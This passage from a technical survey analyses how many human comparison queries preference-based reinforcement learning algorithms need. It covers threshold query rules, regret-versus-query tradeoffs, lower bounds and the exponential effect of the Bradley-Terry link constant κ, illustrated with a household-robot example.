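4. Run the new policy and the previous round's policy once each.
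5. Let x be the difference between the features of the two trajectories. Ask a person only if two independent draws θ₁ and θ₂ from the distribution in step 2 satisfy E|⟨x, θ₁ − θ₂⟩| > u.
6. Add the new policy's transitions to the data in every round, but update Σ only after a comparison.

The random noise makes the agent try policies that could turn out to be good. The query test includes only uncertainty about the reward, whereas the score in Pacchiano and colleagues' coupled algorithm also included uncertainty about the dynamics. If the robot drives behind the sofa for the first time, PR-LSVI records what happened there but makes a comparison query only if the trip differs from the previous trajectory in features whose value is still unclear.

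In the linear case, the expectation in step 5 has a closed form:

E|⟨x, θ₁ − θ₂⟩| = (2σ_r/√π)·‖x‖_{Σ⁻¹}.

This is a constant multiple of the norm that REGIME maximizes when it selects pairs. In the earlier example with distance and collisions, suppose someone has made one comparison, between standing still and a careless crossing. With σ_r = 1, the test gives 1.09 for repeating that comparison, 2.02 for comparing standing still with a careful crossing, and 1.91 for comparing a careful crossing with a careless one. A threshold of 1.5 would rule out the repetition and allow the other two.

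Wu and Sun assume that the feature vector of a trajectory has length at most 1 and the weight vector length at most B. With γ² = κ + B², they prove that with high probability

Regret(T) = Õ(uT√d + √T·d³H^(5/2)γ + d^(17/2)H^(11/2)γ³),

N_hum = Õ(d⁴γ⁴/u²).

Their regret adds the losses of the two policies instead of averaging them, which only doubles it. The first term accounts for the regret from skipping questions. If the learner skips a pair, ‖x‖_{Σ⁻¹} is at most about u/σ_r. The random weights differ from the true ones by about σ_r√d in the norm of Σ, so the error in the predicted reward difference is at most about u√d per round. The second and third terms account for the regret from learning and don't depend on the threshold.

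The query bound can be smaller than the theorem states. Every pair a person compares has a squared norm of at least πu²/(4σ_r²). By the elliptical potential lemma, these squared norms sum to at most about d, up to a logarithmic factor, so the number of comparisons is at most of order σ_r²d/u². Since Wu and Sun choose σ_r of order γ√d, the bound becomes d²γ²/u². They acknowledge that the dependence on d and H may be loose.

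### How the threshold sets the exchange

To see how regret and queries depend on the length of the run, set u = T^(−β) with β between 0 and ½. Leaving out everything except powers of T,

Regret(T) ≈ T^(1−β) and N_hum ≈ T^(2β).

For T = 10⁸ rounds this gives the following values.

| β | Threshold u | Regret | Average loss per round | Comparisons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 10⁸ | 1 | 1 |
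| 1/8 | 0.1 | 10⁷ | 0.1 | 100 |
| 1/4 | 0.01 | 10⁶ | 0.01 | 10,000 |
| 3/8 | 0.001 | 10⁵ | 0.001 | 10⁶ |
| 1/2 | 0.0001 | 10⁴ | 0.0001 | 10⁸ |

With β = ¼, a person answers once in 10,000 rounds on average, and the regret is 100 times what it would be if they answered every round. Reducing the average loss tenfold always takes 100 times as many comparisons. This is the same 1/ε² dependence as in REGIME, and Wu and Sun cite a lower bound with matching exponents.

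With u fixed, the average loss stays near u√d once T exceeds about d⁵H⁵γ²/u² and the constant term has also become small. The number of comparisons then grows only logarithmically. Reducing the loss further requires a lower threshold, so the learner has to choose u based on the length of the run.

These figures describe growth rates and don't estimate how many comparisons are needed in practice. With 10 features and a maximum trajectory reward of B = 1, the omitted factor d²γ² is about 600, which turns 10,000 comparisons into 6 million. The factor in the theorem, d⁴γ⁴, would give 3.7 billion, more than the number of rounds. The regret bound is much looser still. For a robot with 200 steps per episode, the bound's constant term alone is about 10²², so after 10⁸ rounds the theorem guarantees nothing about the robot's behaviour.

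The number of comparisons needed can be independent of T if there is a gap between the best option and the rest. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (2024) studies one-step decisions, such as choosing a response to a prompt. Its algorithm requests a comparison only if an uncertainty bonus, proportional to the same norm, is large enough, and otherwise leaves the policy unchanged. If the best response is always at least Δ better than the next best, Õ(d²/Δ²) comparisons are enough for any number of rounds. The learner doesn't have to resolve reward differences much smaller than Δ, because they can't change which response is best. If the gap is very small or absent, the tradeoff between regret and queries remains.

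### The same test for nonlinear rewards

Wu and Sun extend the test to general classes in an algorithm called Preference-based Thompson Sampling (PbTS). It starts with a prior distribution over rewards and dynamics and updates it after every observation. In each round it draws one reward and one model of the dynamics, computes the best policy for them, and compares a trajectory of this policy with one from the previous round's policy. It asks a person only if two independent draws r and r′ from the current distribution of rewards satisfy

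E|[r(τ₀) − r(τ₁)] − [r′(τ₀) − r′(τ₁)]| > u,

where τ₀ and τ₁ are now the two new trajectories. We can estimate this average by drawing many pairs of reward functions. P2R instead has to find the largest disagreement in its whole set of candidates, which can be a hard optimization problem. The average also gives little weight to candidates that fit the answers poorly, so two far-fetched reward functions can't trigger a question on their own.

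The query bound uses two versions of the eluder dimension of 𝓓, the class of reward differences. The usual version, dim₂, measures earlier disagreement by the root of the sum of squares. The ℓ₁ version, dim₁, adds up absolute values instead. A small sum of absolute values is a stricter condition, so fewer questions count as independent and dim₁ is never larger than dim₂. On average over the prior, the number of comparisons is at most of order

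min{ κ√(T·ι)·dim₁(𝓓, u/2)/u , κ²·ι·dim₂(𝓓, u/2)/u² },

up to logarithmic factors, where ι is the logarithm of a bracketing number, a relative of the covering number.

The first expression comes from a bound of about κ√(Tι)·dim₁ on the total uncertainty over all T rounds. Each question accounts for more than u of this total, so dividing the bound by u limits the number of questions. The second expression matches what the counting lemma gives for a confidence set of squared radius κ²ι, and it depends on T only through logarithms.

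With u = T^(−β), the two expressions grow like T^(½+β)·dim₁ and T^(2β)·dim₂. For T = 10⁸ and β = ¼, these are 10⁶·dim₁ and 10⁴·dim₂, so the ℓ₁ bound is better only if dim₂ is more than 100 times dim₁. At β = ½ the powers of T are equal, so the bound with the smaller dimension is better. Wu and Sun leave open whether one algorithm can achieve T^(2β)·dim₁.

The regret of PbTS, also averaged over the prior, is

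Õ(uT + H²·dim₁(𝓟, 1/T)·√(T·ι_P) + κ·dim₁(𝓓, 1/T)·√(T·ι)),

where 𝓟 is the class of possible dynamics and ι_P is the logarithm of its bracketing number. The complexity of the dynamics appears here but not in the query bound. A complicated environment makes the agent practise longer, and through the second expression this adds at most logarithmic factors to the number of questions. The guarantee still depends on the prior, and a reward to which the prior gives very little probability could cause much larger losses.

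### Query rules since 2025

Most of the recent work on guarantees for general function classes improves the learning algorithm but still assumes a comparison in every round. Feng and Fu (2025), in *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation*, model the optimal action values without separate models of the reward and the dynamics. Like PbTS, they compare the current policy with the previous one, and they prove regret of order √T when the value functions have a small Bellman eluder dimension, a version of the eluder dimension for errors in predicted values. But they drop the query test, so N_hum equals the number of rounds.

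Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao (2026), in *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback*, study environments whose rewards and dynamics are smooth functions described by a kernel. Their regret over K rounds grows like K^(1−a), with

a = (b − 1)²/(2b(b + 1)),

where b > 1 is larger for smoother functions. For b = 2 this is K^(11/12). They emphasize that K one-bit answers suffice, but this is one answer for every pair of trajectories. PR-LSVI can reach regret of order T^(11/12) with only T^(1/6) comparisons in a linear environment, or about 20 for T = 10⁸ without constants. Whether kernel environments allow a similar saving is unclear, because the relevant measure of complexity can itself grow with the number of rounds.

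Ben Yahmed and colleagues compute the quantity that a query rule would need, but use it to choose the pair. For one-step decisions, their algorithm GINOP selects the options x and x′ that maximize

f̂(x) + f̂(x′) + ω(x, x′),

where f̂ is the estimated reward and ω is the largest disagreement between plausible rewards about the difference between the two options. Since ω(x, x) is zero, the bonus discourages comparing an option with itself. P2R uses the same kind of disagreement to decide whether to ask at all. Adding a threshold to GINOP would be natural, since a pair with a small ω has a nearly certain reward difference, but the published algorithm asks in every round.

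*Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) uses a disagreement threshold to select queries. The method keeps an ensemble of reward models and randomly pairs segments of a new trajectory with segments of earlier ones. A pair's disagreement score is 0 if all models prefer the same segment and 1 if they split evenly. The method discards pairs that score at or below the threshold, and the agent keeps planning new trajectories until enough pairs score above it.

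This score measures disagreement about which segment is better, not how much better it is. If one model rates a careful crossing 0.5 above a careless one and another rates it 3 above, both rank the careful crossing higher and the score is 0. The test in PbTS would detect the difference of 2.5. That difference matters when the agent must choose between a safe route and a gamble. A comparison could help to resolve it, since the two models predict different probabilities, 62% and 95%, that the careful crossing will be preferred.

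*OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a fixed dataset of trajectories, so the agent collects no new environment samples. The learner trains several reward models on resampled answers and a value function for each. It then requests a comparison of the two trajectories whose estimated difference in value varies most across the models, and updates the models after each answer before selecting another pair. The aim is to resolve uncertainty about the best policy, so uncertainty that affects only the reward of irrelevant behaviour can remain.

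Yang and colleagues argue that the eluder dimension of the optimal value functions is often much smaller than that of the rewards. They report good results on simulated manipulation tasks with as few as ten queries. Their rule ranks pairs instead of testing them against a threshold, so the budget determines how many questions people answer. The rule also can't make up for behaviour missing from the dataset.

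### Compared with exploring first

Asking during learning usually requires fewer episodes in the environment. The reward-free methods have to prepare for every possible reward, which takes H³S²A/ε² episodes in a finite environment, while P2R with UCBVI-BF needs H³SA/ε². For 1,000 states this is a thousandfold reduction. Wang and colleagues give the extra exploration needed by reward-free methods as a reason not to learn the whole reward in advance. In linear environments the advantage is less clear, because the best reward-free bounds have the same dependence on d as the lower bound for a known reward.

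The agent also behaves differently during learning. With PR-LSVI, early answers steer it towards better policies, so it can achieve low regret, whereas a long exploration phase is run without regard to how badly the agent performs. This matters if the robot is already working in someone's home. As PR-LSVI's policies improve, people also increasingly compare reasonable crossings with each other, while under REGIME they may have to compare two policies that nobody would use.

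Exploring first is easier on the person's schedule, since all the questions are ready at once. P2R interrupts training up to d_R times, each time for a large batch of identical comparisons. PR-LSVI and PbTS request one comparison at a time, at unpredictable times. After a million rounds without a question, the robot may open a door for the first time and record something whose value is unclear. If no one is available to answer, it has to wait or continue with an uncertain reward. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues reduce the waiting by updating the policy only occasionally, so people can answer several questions in parallel.

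Adding more labelers can't make up for missing environment samples in either design. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) analyses the case where several sources judge the same pair of trajectories. The additional labels don't reduce the part of the regret that comes from unknown dynamics, because all the sources see the same trajectories.

The better design also depends on what changes later. If the robot gets a new owner with different preferences, REGIME's trajectories remain useful. An agent that asked as it learned has mostly visited places that were promising under the old owner's reward, so it may have to explore again. But if the same owner moves to a new home, what the agent learned about the reward still holds. With a threshold rule, it then asks only about situations that differ from the old ones in features whose value is still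 uncertain.

A change in the owner's preferences is harder to detect. Suppose someone who never minded collisions buys a glass table. The earlier answers still make the old reward look certain, so the disagreement stays below u and the learner doesn't ask the question that would reveal the change.

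## Lower bounds on the number of comparisons

The upper bounds so far on the number of comparisons grow like 1/ε² as the target accuracy ε shrinks, whether the learner fixes its queries in advance or makes them only when uncertain. A lower bound shows how much a better algorithm could still reduce this number. The arguments below count only comparisons and allow unlimited environment samples.

### Two options and a small difference

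Suppose the robot has two routes, and the learner knows that one is better by Δ but not which. Under the Bradley-Terry model, each answer favors the better route with probability σ(Δ), which is about ½ + Δ/4 when Δ is small. There are two hypotheses, one for each route being the better one. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log-likelihood ratio, measures how well the answers distinguish them. One answer contributes

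Δ·(2σ(Δ) − 1) = Δ·tanh(Δ/2) ≤ Δ²/2,

and the contributions of independent answers add up. A standard inequality says that for any decision rule, the error probabilities under the two hypotheses sum to at least ½·exp(−KL). If each is at most δ, the number of comparisons N must satisfy

N ≥ (2/Δ²)·log(1/(4δ)).

For a gap of Δ = 0.1 and an error probability of 5%, the lower bound is 322 comparisons. A majority vote, which is a simple method, needs about 1,100, within a factor of four of the bound. A gap of 0.01 requires a hundred times as many comparisons.

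To find an ε-optimal policy, the learner doesn't need to tell which of two routes is better when their values differ by less than ε, since either is then good enough. The hardest case is a gap just above ε, which gives the 1/ε² dependence. More driving can't help the learner tell which route is better, because the robot's movements have the same distribution under both hypotheses.

### From one direction to d

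Now suppose the robot passes d obstacles, each on the left or the right, and the person slightly prefers one side of each. Feature i is 1/√d if the robot passes obstacle i on the left and −1/√d if on the right. Each weight is either 4ε/√d or −4ε/√d, so each wrong choice lowers the reward by 8ε/d.

Changing the sign of one weight alters the reward difference between any two routes by at most 16ε/d. For the logistic link, the KL divergence of one answer is at most an eighth of the square of this change, or 32ε²/d². If we average over all 2^d combinations of signs, the probability of choosing the wrong side at an obstacle is at least ¼·exp(−32Nε²/d²). With d obstacles that each cost 8ε/d, the expected loss is at least

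2ε·exp(−32Nε²/d²).

This is at most ε only if

N ≥ (log 2/32)·d²/ε² ≈ d²/(46ε²).

The bound also holds if the learner chooses each question based on earlier answers. It grows with d² because a comparison can give only a little information about each obstacle, even though it can cover all of them at once. For 20 features and ε = 0.1, the learner needs at least 870 comparisons, while REGIME's bound without constants gave about a million for a maximum reward of 1. The two bounds depend on d and ε in the same way.

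The argument also determines most of the dependence on the horizon H. If the weights can differ from step to step, there are Hd of them, and replacing d with Hd gives a lower bound of H²d²/(46ε²) comparisons when total rewards are at most 1 and ε is at most ¼. The factor of H² that remained in the sharper version of REGIME's bound is therefore unavoidable. If the weights are the same at every step, the lower bound does not depend on H.

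### One bit per answer

A counting argument gives another lower bound, which holds even if people never make mistakes. N comparisons can produce at most 2^N different sequences of answers, so a deterministic learner can return at most 2^N different policies. If no policy is ε-optimal for more than one of M possible reward functions, the learner needs at least log₂ M comparisons to return an ε-optimal policy for every one of them.

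For linear rewards, suppose both the weight vector and the available feature vectors can be any vectors of length 1 in d dimensions. One choice is then ε-optimal only for weight vectors within a small angle of it. These make up at most a fraction ½·(2ε)^((d−1)/2) of all directions, and covering every direction takes at least

1 + ((d − 1)/2)·log₂(1/(2ε)) answers.

With 20 features and ε = 0.001, this bound is 87 answers. The bound for noisy answers is 8.7 million, a hundred thousand times as many. Most of those are needed because answers to close comparisons are inconsistent, and very few because each answer gives only one bit.

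### Low regret requires continued questions

*Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) proved a lower bound for learners that must choose well throughout learning. In each round, the learner sees a situation, picks two of A options and decides whether to ask which is better. Both options count towards the regret even if the learner doesn't ask.

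Their Theorem 5 applies to any learner whose expected regret over T rounds is at most of order √A·T^(1−β) on every problem, for some β > 0. On at least one problem, such a learner makes at least order T^(2β) comparison queries on average. With β = ½, regret of order √T requires order T queries, so the learner has to query in a constant fraction of rounds.

The proof proceeds as follows.

1. Replace comparisons by a simpler problem in which each option pays 0 or 1 at random and the learner decides whether to look at the payment. Any comparison-based learner can work on this problem if we report the option with the higher payment as the winner and break ties at random. A lower bound for the simpler problem therefore applies to comparisons too.
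2. Take a problem in which one option is best and all others are worse by Δ. Construct a second problem by raising the average payment of one inferior option by 2Δ, which makes it the best.
3. A learner that chooses this option in more than half of the rounds loses at least TΔ/2 in the original problem. One that chooses it in at most half of the rounds loses at least TΔ/2 in the modified problem. To have low regret in both, the learner must tell them apart.
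4. Only the payments it looks at can distinguish the problems. The KL divergence is the expected number of observed payments from the changed option, times a term of order Δ². Rounds without a query add nothing.
5. Set Δ to 40√A·T^(−β). The learner then needs order 1/Δ² observations of each inferior option, or A/Δ² in total, which is of order T^(2β).

The bound for d features gives the same exponent more directly. If regret is C·T^(1−β), a policy picked at random from those the learner played has an expected shortfall of C·T^(−β). Substituting this for ε gives at least d²T^(2β)/(46C²) comparisons. A learner with regret d√T, the best possible order for linear rewards, must therefore request comparisons in at least 1/46 of the rounds. Wu and Sun apply Theorem 5 to whole trajectories, since a one-step decision is a special case of an episode.

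The theorem is consistent with the designs that explore first, because they aim for a good final policy. Zhan and colleagues fix ε, so the number of comparisons stays the same however long the agent uses the policy. Ignoring constants, an accuracy of ε = 0.01 takes 10,000 comparisons. Over T = 10⁸ further rounds, this policy may lose 10⁶ in total, which is T^(3/4), so β is ¼ and T^(2β) is 10,000. Over T = 10¹⁰ rounds, it may lose 10⁸, so β is 0.2 and T^(2β) is again 10,000. The required number of queries grows with T only if the average loss per round has to keep shrinking.

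### What a gap changes

The gap in Theorem 5's hard problem shrinks as the run length T grows. If the best option instead always leads by at least a fixed Δ, the learner can eventually stop asking for comparisons.

AURORA, the algorithm of Sekhari and colleagues, makes use of such a gap without knowing its size. It keeps every preference function that is consistent with earlier answers and lists the option each function ranks first. If they all agree, it plays that option and asks nothing. Otherwise it asks about two options from the list. As long as the list contains more than one option, some remaining function misjudges a preference by at least Δ, and the counting lemma for the eluder dimension limits how often this can happen. Up to logarithmic factors, the bounds are

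Regret ≤ min{ √(A·T·b), A²b²·dim(Δ)/Δ },

Queries ≤ min{ T, A³b³·dim(Δ)²/Δ² },

where dim(Δ) is the eluder dimension at scale Δ and b allows for noise. For linear classes b is about d.

Sekhari and colleagues conjecture that the dependence on the eluder dimension can be improved. Part of their proof already improves it when T is large enough compared with the gap, giving about A²b·dim(Δ)/Δ² queries, which is linear in the dimension. The squared dimension in their bound comes from shorter runs, where they count every round as a query.

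Their bound without a uniform gap shows how sensitive the saving is to close calls. If T_ε is the number of rounds in which the best option leads by at most ε, the query bound becomes

T_ε²·b/A + A³b³·dim(ε)²/ε².

The first term exceeds T once T_ε is larger than √(AT/b). If A and b are equal, a thousand close calls in a million rounds are enough to make the bound useless. AURORA may still ask fewer than T questions, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

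Sekhari and colleagues extend AURORA to episodes of H steps by running a separate copy for each step, which multiplies the query bound by H. The expert compares two actions by the reward that would follow if the expert's policy were used for the remaining steps. The learner's guarantee is relative to this policy, although the learner can do better than the expert. Matching the expert's policy is easier than finding the best policy in an unknown environment.

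In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, Ji, He and Gu remove the dependence on A for linear rewards, but their algorithm has to know Δ to set its query threshold. At a low enough threshold, the total error in an option's estimated lead is below Δ whenever the algorithm skips a question. The option it ranks first must then be the best, so skipped rounds cause no regret. The number of queries is at most of order d/u² for a threshold u, and u has to be about Δ/(κ√d), so the full bound is

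κ²d²/Δ².

The published short form, d²/Δ², omits κ. The appendix has d instead of √d in the threshold, which would add another factor of d. The regret of order d²/Δ covers only the first option of each pair. The second option is chosen at random, and its losses would grow in proportion to T if they were included.

Sekhari and colleagues prove that any algorithm whose regret grows more slowly than every power of T needs on the order of A/Δ² queries on some problem with gap Δ, once T is large enough. With A = d unrelated options, this lower bound is d/Δ², a factor of κ²d below the upper bound of Ji, He and Gu. That upper bound is independent of T only for a fixed failure probability. To keep the expected regret small as well, the failure probability has to shrink like 1/T, which introduces logarithms of T into the bound.

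The gap Δ also matters when a learner must return an exactly optimal policy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (2024) sets this goal and requires success with probability at least 1 − δ. In each episode, the algorithm decides which policy to run and whether to ask for a comparison, and it also chooses when to stop. By the two-option argument, no fixed number of comparisons is enough for all problems, because 1/Δ² grows without limit as Δ shrinks. Accepting an ε-optimal policy avoids this problem.

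### KL-regularised objectives

When developers train language models on preferences, they usually penalize the model for moving far from a reference policy π₀. The objective is then

average reward − (1/η)·KL(π ‖ π₀),

where a larger η means a weaker penalty. For one-step decisions, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, proved that regret under this objective grows only like log T. Their algorithm plays the optimal policy for the current estimates and compares its response with one from the reference policy. It receives an answer in every round, so the theorem by itself doesn't reduce the number of queries.

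The smaller regret comes from the shape of the objective. The best regularised policy is random, and its probabilities change smoothly with the estimated rewards, so a small estimation error causes a loss proportional to its square. With two options that are equally likely under π₀, the loss is at most about η/8 times the squared error in the reward difference. If the two rewards are close, N comparisons leave a squared error of about 4/N, and the loss is about

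η/(2N).

Reaching accuracy ε thus takes about η/(2ε) comparisons instead of order 1/ε². With η = 10 and ε = 0.01, this is 500 comparisons instead of about 10,000.

However, these comparisons are for finding the best regularised policy, which in the same example can earn up to 0.28/η less than the best unregularised one, or 0.028 for η = 10. Reducing this shortfall to ε requires η ≈ 0.28/ε, and substituting that into η/(2ε) gives 0.14/ε². The number of comparisons therefore grows as 1/ε² again if the penalty is used only to find the policy with the highest reward. The bound of Wu and colleagues is much worse in this case because it contains a factor of exp(η), which is about 10¹² for ε = 0.01.

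Logarithmic regret still requires frequent queries. If the learner makes N queries in total, its loss in every round is at least of order η/N, so regret R over T rounds requires at least order ηT/R queries. For R of order log T, this is T/log T, or about 5 million queries in 10⁸ rounds, ignoring constants. For regret of T^(1−β), the requirement falls from T^(2β) to T^β. This calculation covers two options with nearly equal rewards, and Wu and colleagues don't give a query rule that achieves these rates in general.

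*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) measures only whether the learned reward ranks the best response first. It assumes that in every reward function in the class, the best response leads by some minimum margin. With a compactness condition, this implies that a wrong reward function causes either no loss or at least some fixed loss. Any function that causes a loss also fits the answers worse by a fixed amount on average, so the probability of selecting it falls exponentially with the number of comparisons.

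With Kang's fixed margin, the expected loss is at most ε after order log(1/ε) comparisons, and the total loss over all rounds stays bounded. This is consistent with the 1/ε² lower bound, which uses gaps that shrink with ε. The size of Kang's margin affects the constant in front of log(1/ε). The online version collects an answer in every round, but because the loss falls exponentially, a learner could stop after a multiple of log T answers and keep the expected loss of its top-ranked responses bounded over T rounds. Kang's measure excludes losses from the random responses that people compare during learning.

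### Whether the eluder dimension is necessary

For nonlinear rewards, the upper bounds on queries depend on the eluder dimension. This dependence is unavoidable in the example where the person wants the robot to stop on one of n tiles. If neither trajectory ends on that tile, the person is equally likely to pick either one, so the answer doesn't reveal where the tile is.

Suppose the hidden tile is equally likely to be any of the n tiles. A learner that makes N comparisons can compare at most 2N tiles and name one more at the end, so it succeeds with probability at most (2N + 1)/n. To succeed half the time, it needs at least n/4 − ½ comparisons. For a million tiles, this is about 250,000, while the counting argument gives a lower bound of only 20.

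The cost of comparing unrelated options also shows that order n comparisons are enough, up to logarithmic factors. Saad, Thuot and Verzelen (2026), in *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits*, study how to find an option that beats every other in a majority of comparisons. One of their bounds is

log(1/δ)·Σ 1/g_i²,

where g_i is the probability that the winner beats option i, minus ½. In the tile example every g_i is about 0.23, so the sum is about 19n. They note that this bound is optimal if the winner is also the strongest opponent of every other option, which is always true under the Bradley-Terry model.

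Without that condition, the learner can sometimes use fewer comparisons by ruling out an option through a comparison that doesn't involve the winner. This helps when the winner barely beats an option that loses clearly to a third. The learner first has to find that third option, so it must trade off searching for informative pairs against confirming the result. Saad and colleagues prove matching lower bounds for this tradeoff.

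With a different set of available trajectories, the eluder dimension can greatly overestimate the number of comparisons needed. Suppose the robot can cover any set of tiles in one trajectory and earns the reward by driving over the hidden tile at any time. The learner can then compare a route over half of the remaining tiles with a route over the other half. Twenty such steps find one tile in a million. Repeating each comparison about 30 times makes the final result at least 95% reliable, so the learner uses roughly 600 comparisons in total. The eluder dimension is still of order n because a learner could ask about one tile at a time. The trajectories the environment allows determine whether the learner can avoid this worst-case order of questions.

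Ben Yahmed and colleagues change the definition of the eluder dimension to fit preference data. Their version compares each candidate only with the true reward function. It measures disagreement on earlier questions by how much worse the candidate predicts the answers, and disagreement on a new question by the squared error times the local slope of the link function. If d_σ is the resulting dimension and 𝒩 a covering number, the regret in one-step problems is at most of order

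√(T·log 𝒩·d_σ) + κ·log 𝒩·d_σ².

For linear rewards, the regret bound becomes d√T + κd³, whose leading term matches a known lower bound. For general classes, the paper proves only the upper bound and says that its tightness is hard to assess. It doesn't show that every class with a large d_σ requires high regret, and it proves no lower bound on the number of queries. In the tile example, d_σ is still of order n.

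### How far the known bounds agree

The effect of κ is harder to determine than that of d or ε. In one-step problems, good options have similar rewards, so comparisons between them fall on the steep part of the link function. This lets Ben Yahmed and colleagues confine κ to a smaller term. Dividing their linear bound by T shows that d²/ε² + κd³/ε comparisons are enough for an ε-optimal choice.

In environments with random outcomes, a good policy may never produce two trajectories that are both informative and close in reward. Suppose a safe route always earns m, while a risky one earns either 0 or x with equal probability. The learner knows m but not whether x is slightly above or below 2m. The most informative question compares a successful risky crossing with a safe one, and their rewards differ by about m. The inverse slope of the link function at that difference is

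2 + e^m + e^(−m) ≈ 2 + √κ,

since the largest reward difference is about 2m. Choosing the better route to within ε therefore takes order √κ/ε² comparisons. With a maximum reward of 10, κ is about 22,000 and the inverse slope is about 150 instead of the minimum of 4. The dependence on κ doesn't disappear here as ε shrinks.

| Goal | Sufficient comparisons | Necessary comparisons |
| --- | --- | --- |
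| ε-optimal final policy, same weights at every step | κ²d²/ε² (Zhan and colleagues, simplified) | d²/ε²; √κ/ε² in the example with a risky route |
| ε-optimal final policy, separate weights at each step | κ²H²d²/ε² (the same method) | H²d²/ε² |
| ε-optimal one-step choice, linear reward | d²/ε² + κd³/ε (Ben Yahmed and colleagues) | d²/ε² |
| Regret of order T^(1−β), linear environment | d⁴γ⁴T^(2β) (Wu and Sun) | T^(2β) (Sekhari and colleagues) |
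| Low regret with a known gap Δ, one-step choice | κ²d²/Δ² (Ji, He and Gu) | d/Δ² (Sekhari and colleagues) |

The table omits constants and logarithmic factors, and the rows with H assume total rewards of order 1. In the row for regret, γ² is κ plus the squared bound on the weights, and the lower bound shows only the dependence on T. For final policies with linear rewards, the upper and lower bounds depend on d, H and ε in the same way. The likelihood-ratio bound of Schlaginhaufen and colleagues would reduce κ² to κ in the upper bounds for final policies, but the lower bounds would still be smaller, with √κ in place of κ.

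No matching lower bound in d, H or κ is known for Wu and Sun's algorithm. For general reward classes, no known complexity measure gives both an upper and a lower bound on the number of queries. None of these works proves a joint lower bound on N_env and N_hum. Such a bound would show whether a learner that explores less needs more comparisons, which matters for physical robots because their episodes are also expensive.

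## How the model of human answers limits the saving

Separating comparison queries from environment samples removes the environment from the bound on comparisons, but not the factor κ, which grows exponentially with the largest possible reward difference. If that difference is large enough, learning the reward takes more trajectories than learning the dynamics, and the bound no longer shows a saving.

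The growth comes from the flat ends of the logistic curve. A trajectory that is better by 10 wins 99.995% of comparisons, and one that is better by 11 wins 99.998%. The learner can tell these cases apart only by counting how often the worse trajectory wins, which is about once in 22,000 comparisons in the first case and once in 60,000 in the second. A difference of 0 is much easier to tell from a difference of 1, because the win rates are 50% and 73%. Measured by KL divergence, each answer carries about 7,000 times as much information for telling 0 from 1 as for telling 10 from 11.

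Rescaling the rewards doesn't help, because the Bradley-Terry model ties their unit to the odds that one trajectory is preferred to another. Dividing all rewards by 10 makes the link function ten times steeper in the middle and leaves the same pairs of trajectories on its flat ends. Large total rewards are also common. Zhan and colleagues point out that the total can grow in proportion to the horizon if the agent earns something at every step. For example, a robot that earns 0.05 per step reaches 10 after 200 steps.

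### Where the saving vanishes

In the earlier example with 1,000 states, 10 actions, 20 features and a target accuracy of 0.1, the dynamics term is 2 × 10¹⁰ whatever the rewards are. The comparison term changes as follows, again without constants and logarithms.

| Maximum trajectory reward | κ | Comparison term κ²d²/ε² | Trajectory pairs per comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5.1 | 1.0 × 10⁶ | 19,000 |
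| 3 | 22 | 2.0 × 10⁷ | 1,000 |
| 5 | 150 | 9.1 × 10⁸ | 23 |
| 6.6 | 740 | 2.2 × 10¹⁰ | 1.9 |
| 8 | 3,000 | 3.6 × 10¹¹ | 1.06 |
| 10 | 22,000 | 1.9 × 10¹³ | 1.001 |

The comparison term overtakes the dynamics term at a maximum reward of about 6.6. At a maximum reward of 10, people have to judge practically every pair of trajectories the agent produces, as in the coupled algorithm. In the formula that Zhan and colleagues print, κ grows like exp(2r_max), which would lower the crossing point to 3.3, but they use the correct rate, exp(r_max), when they discuss this drawback.

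The likelihood-ratio bound of Schlaginhaufen and colleagues replaces κ² with κ, which raises the maximum reward at which the two terms meet to about 13. But better proofs cannot remove the exponential growth entirely. In the earlier example with a safe and a risky route, any learner that compares trajectories needs on the order of √κ/ε² answers, which still grows like exp(r_max/2).

### Comparing actions by their long-run advantage

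Zhan and colleagues' own remedy, REGIME-action, changes the question. A person sees one situation and two possible actions, and says which action is better if the agent acts optimally afterwards. The advantage A_h(s,a) is the value of taking action a in state s at step h and then following the best policy, minus the value of following the best policy straight away. It is zero for the best action and negative for worse ones. The model of the answers is

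Pr(a₁ preferred to a₀) = σ(A_h(s,a₁) − A_h(s,a₀)).

Let B_adv be the size of the largest advantage. It never exceeds r_max and is often much smaller, because an agent can usually recover from one mistake. For example, a wrong turn may delay the robot by a few seconds even if the whole crossing is worth 10.

The algorithm assumes that advantages are linear in known features, A_h(s,a) = ⟨φ_h(s,a), ξ_h⟩, with unknown weights ξ_h for each step.

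1. For each step h, start a separate design matrix Σ_h = λI.
2. Find the two policies π⁰ and π¹ whose actions at step h differ most in their average features, measured in the norm of Σ_h⁻¹. The average runs over the states that π⁰ reaches.
3. Add the outer product of this difference to Σ_h, and repeat until there are N pairs of policies for the step.
4. For each pair, run π⁰ up to step h. In the state it reaches, draw one action from each policy.
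5. Send all the questions to people.
6. Fit ξ_h to the answers for each step by maximum likelihood.
7. Return the policy that always takes the action with the highest estimated advantage.

A standard identity explains why the states come from π⁰. A policy's total loss is the sum of the advantages it gives up in the states it visits itself:

V(π*) − V(π̂) = Σ_h E_{s∼π̂}[A_h(s,π*) − A_h(s,π̂)].

Each term depends on a feature difference of the kind in step 2, with π̂ as π⁰ and π* as π¹. The coverage argument for REGIME then applies to each step. The errors of the H steps add up, which contributes a factor of H² to the number of comparisons. Theorem 3 requires λ ≥ 4R² and

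N ≥ Õ(λκ_adv²B²R²H²d²·log(1/δ)/ε²), where κ_adv = 2 + exp(B_adv) + exp(−B_adv).

Here B bounds the length of ξ_h, and R bounds the length of the features. The returned policy is then ε-optimal with probability at least 1 − δ. N is the number of questions for one step, so people answer HN questions in total.

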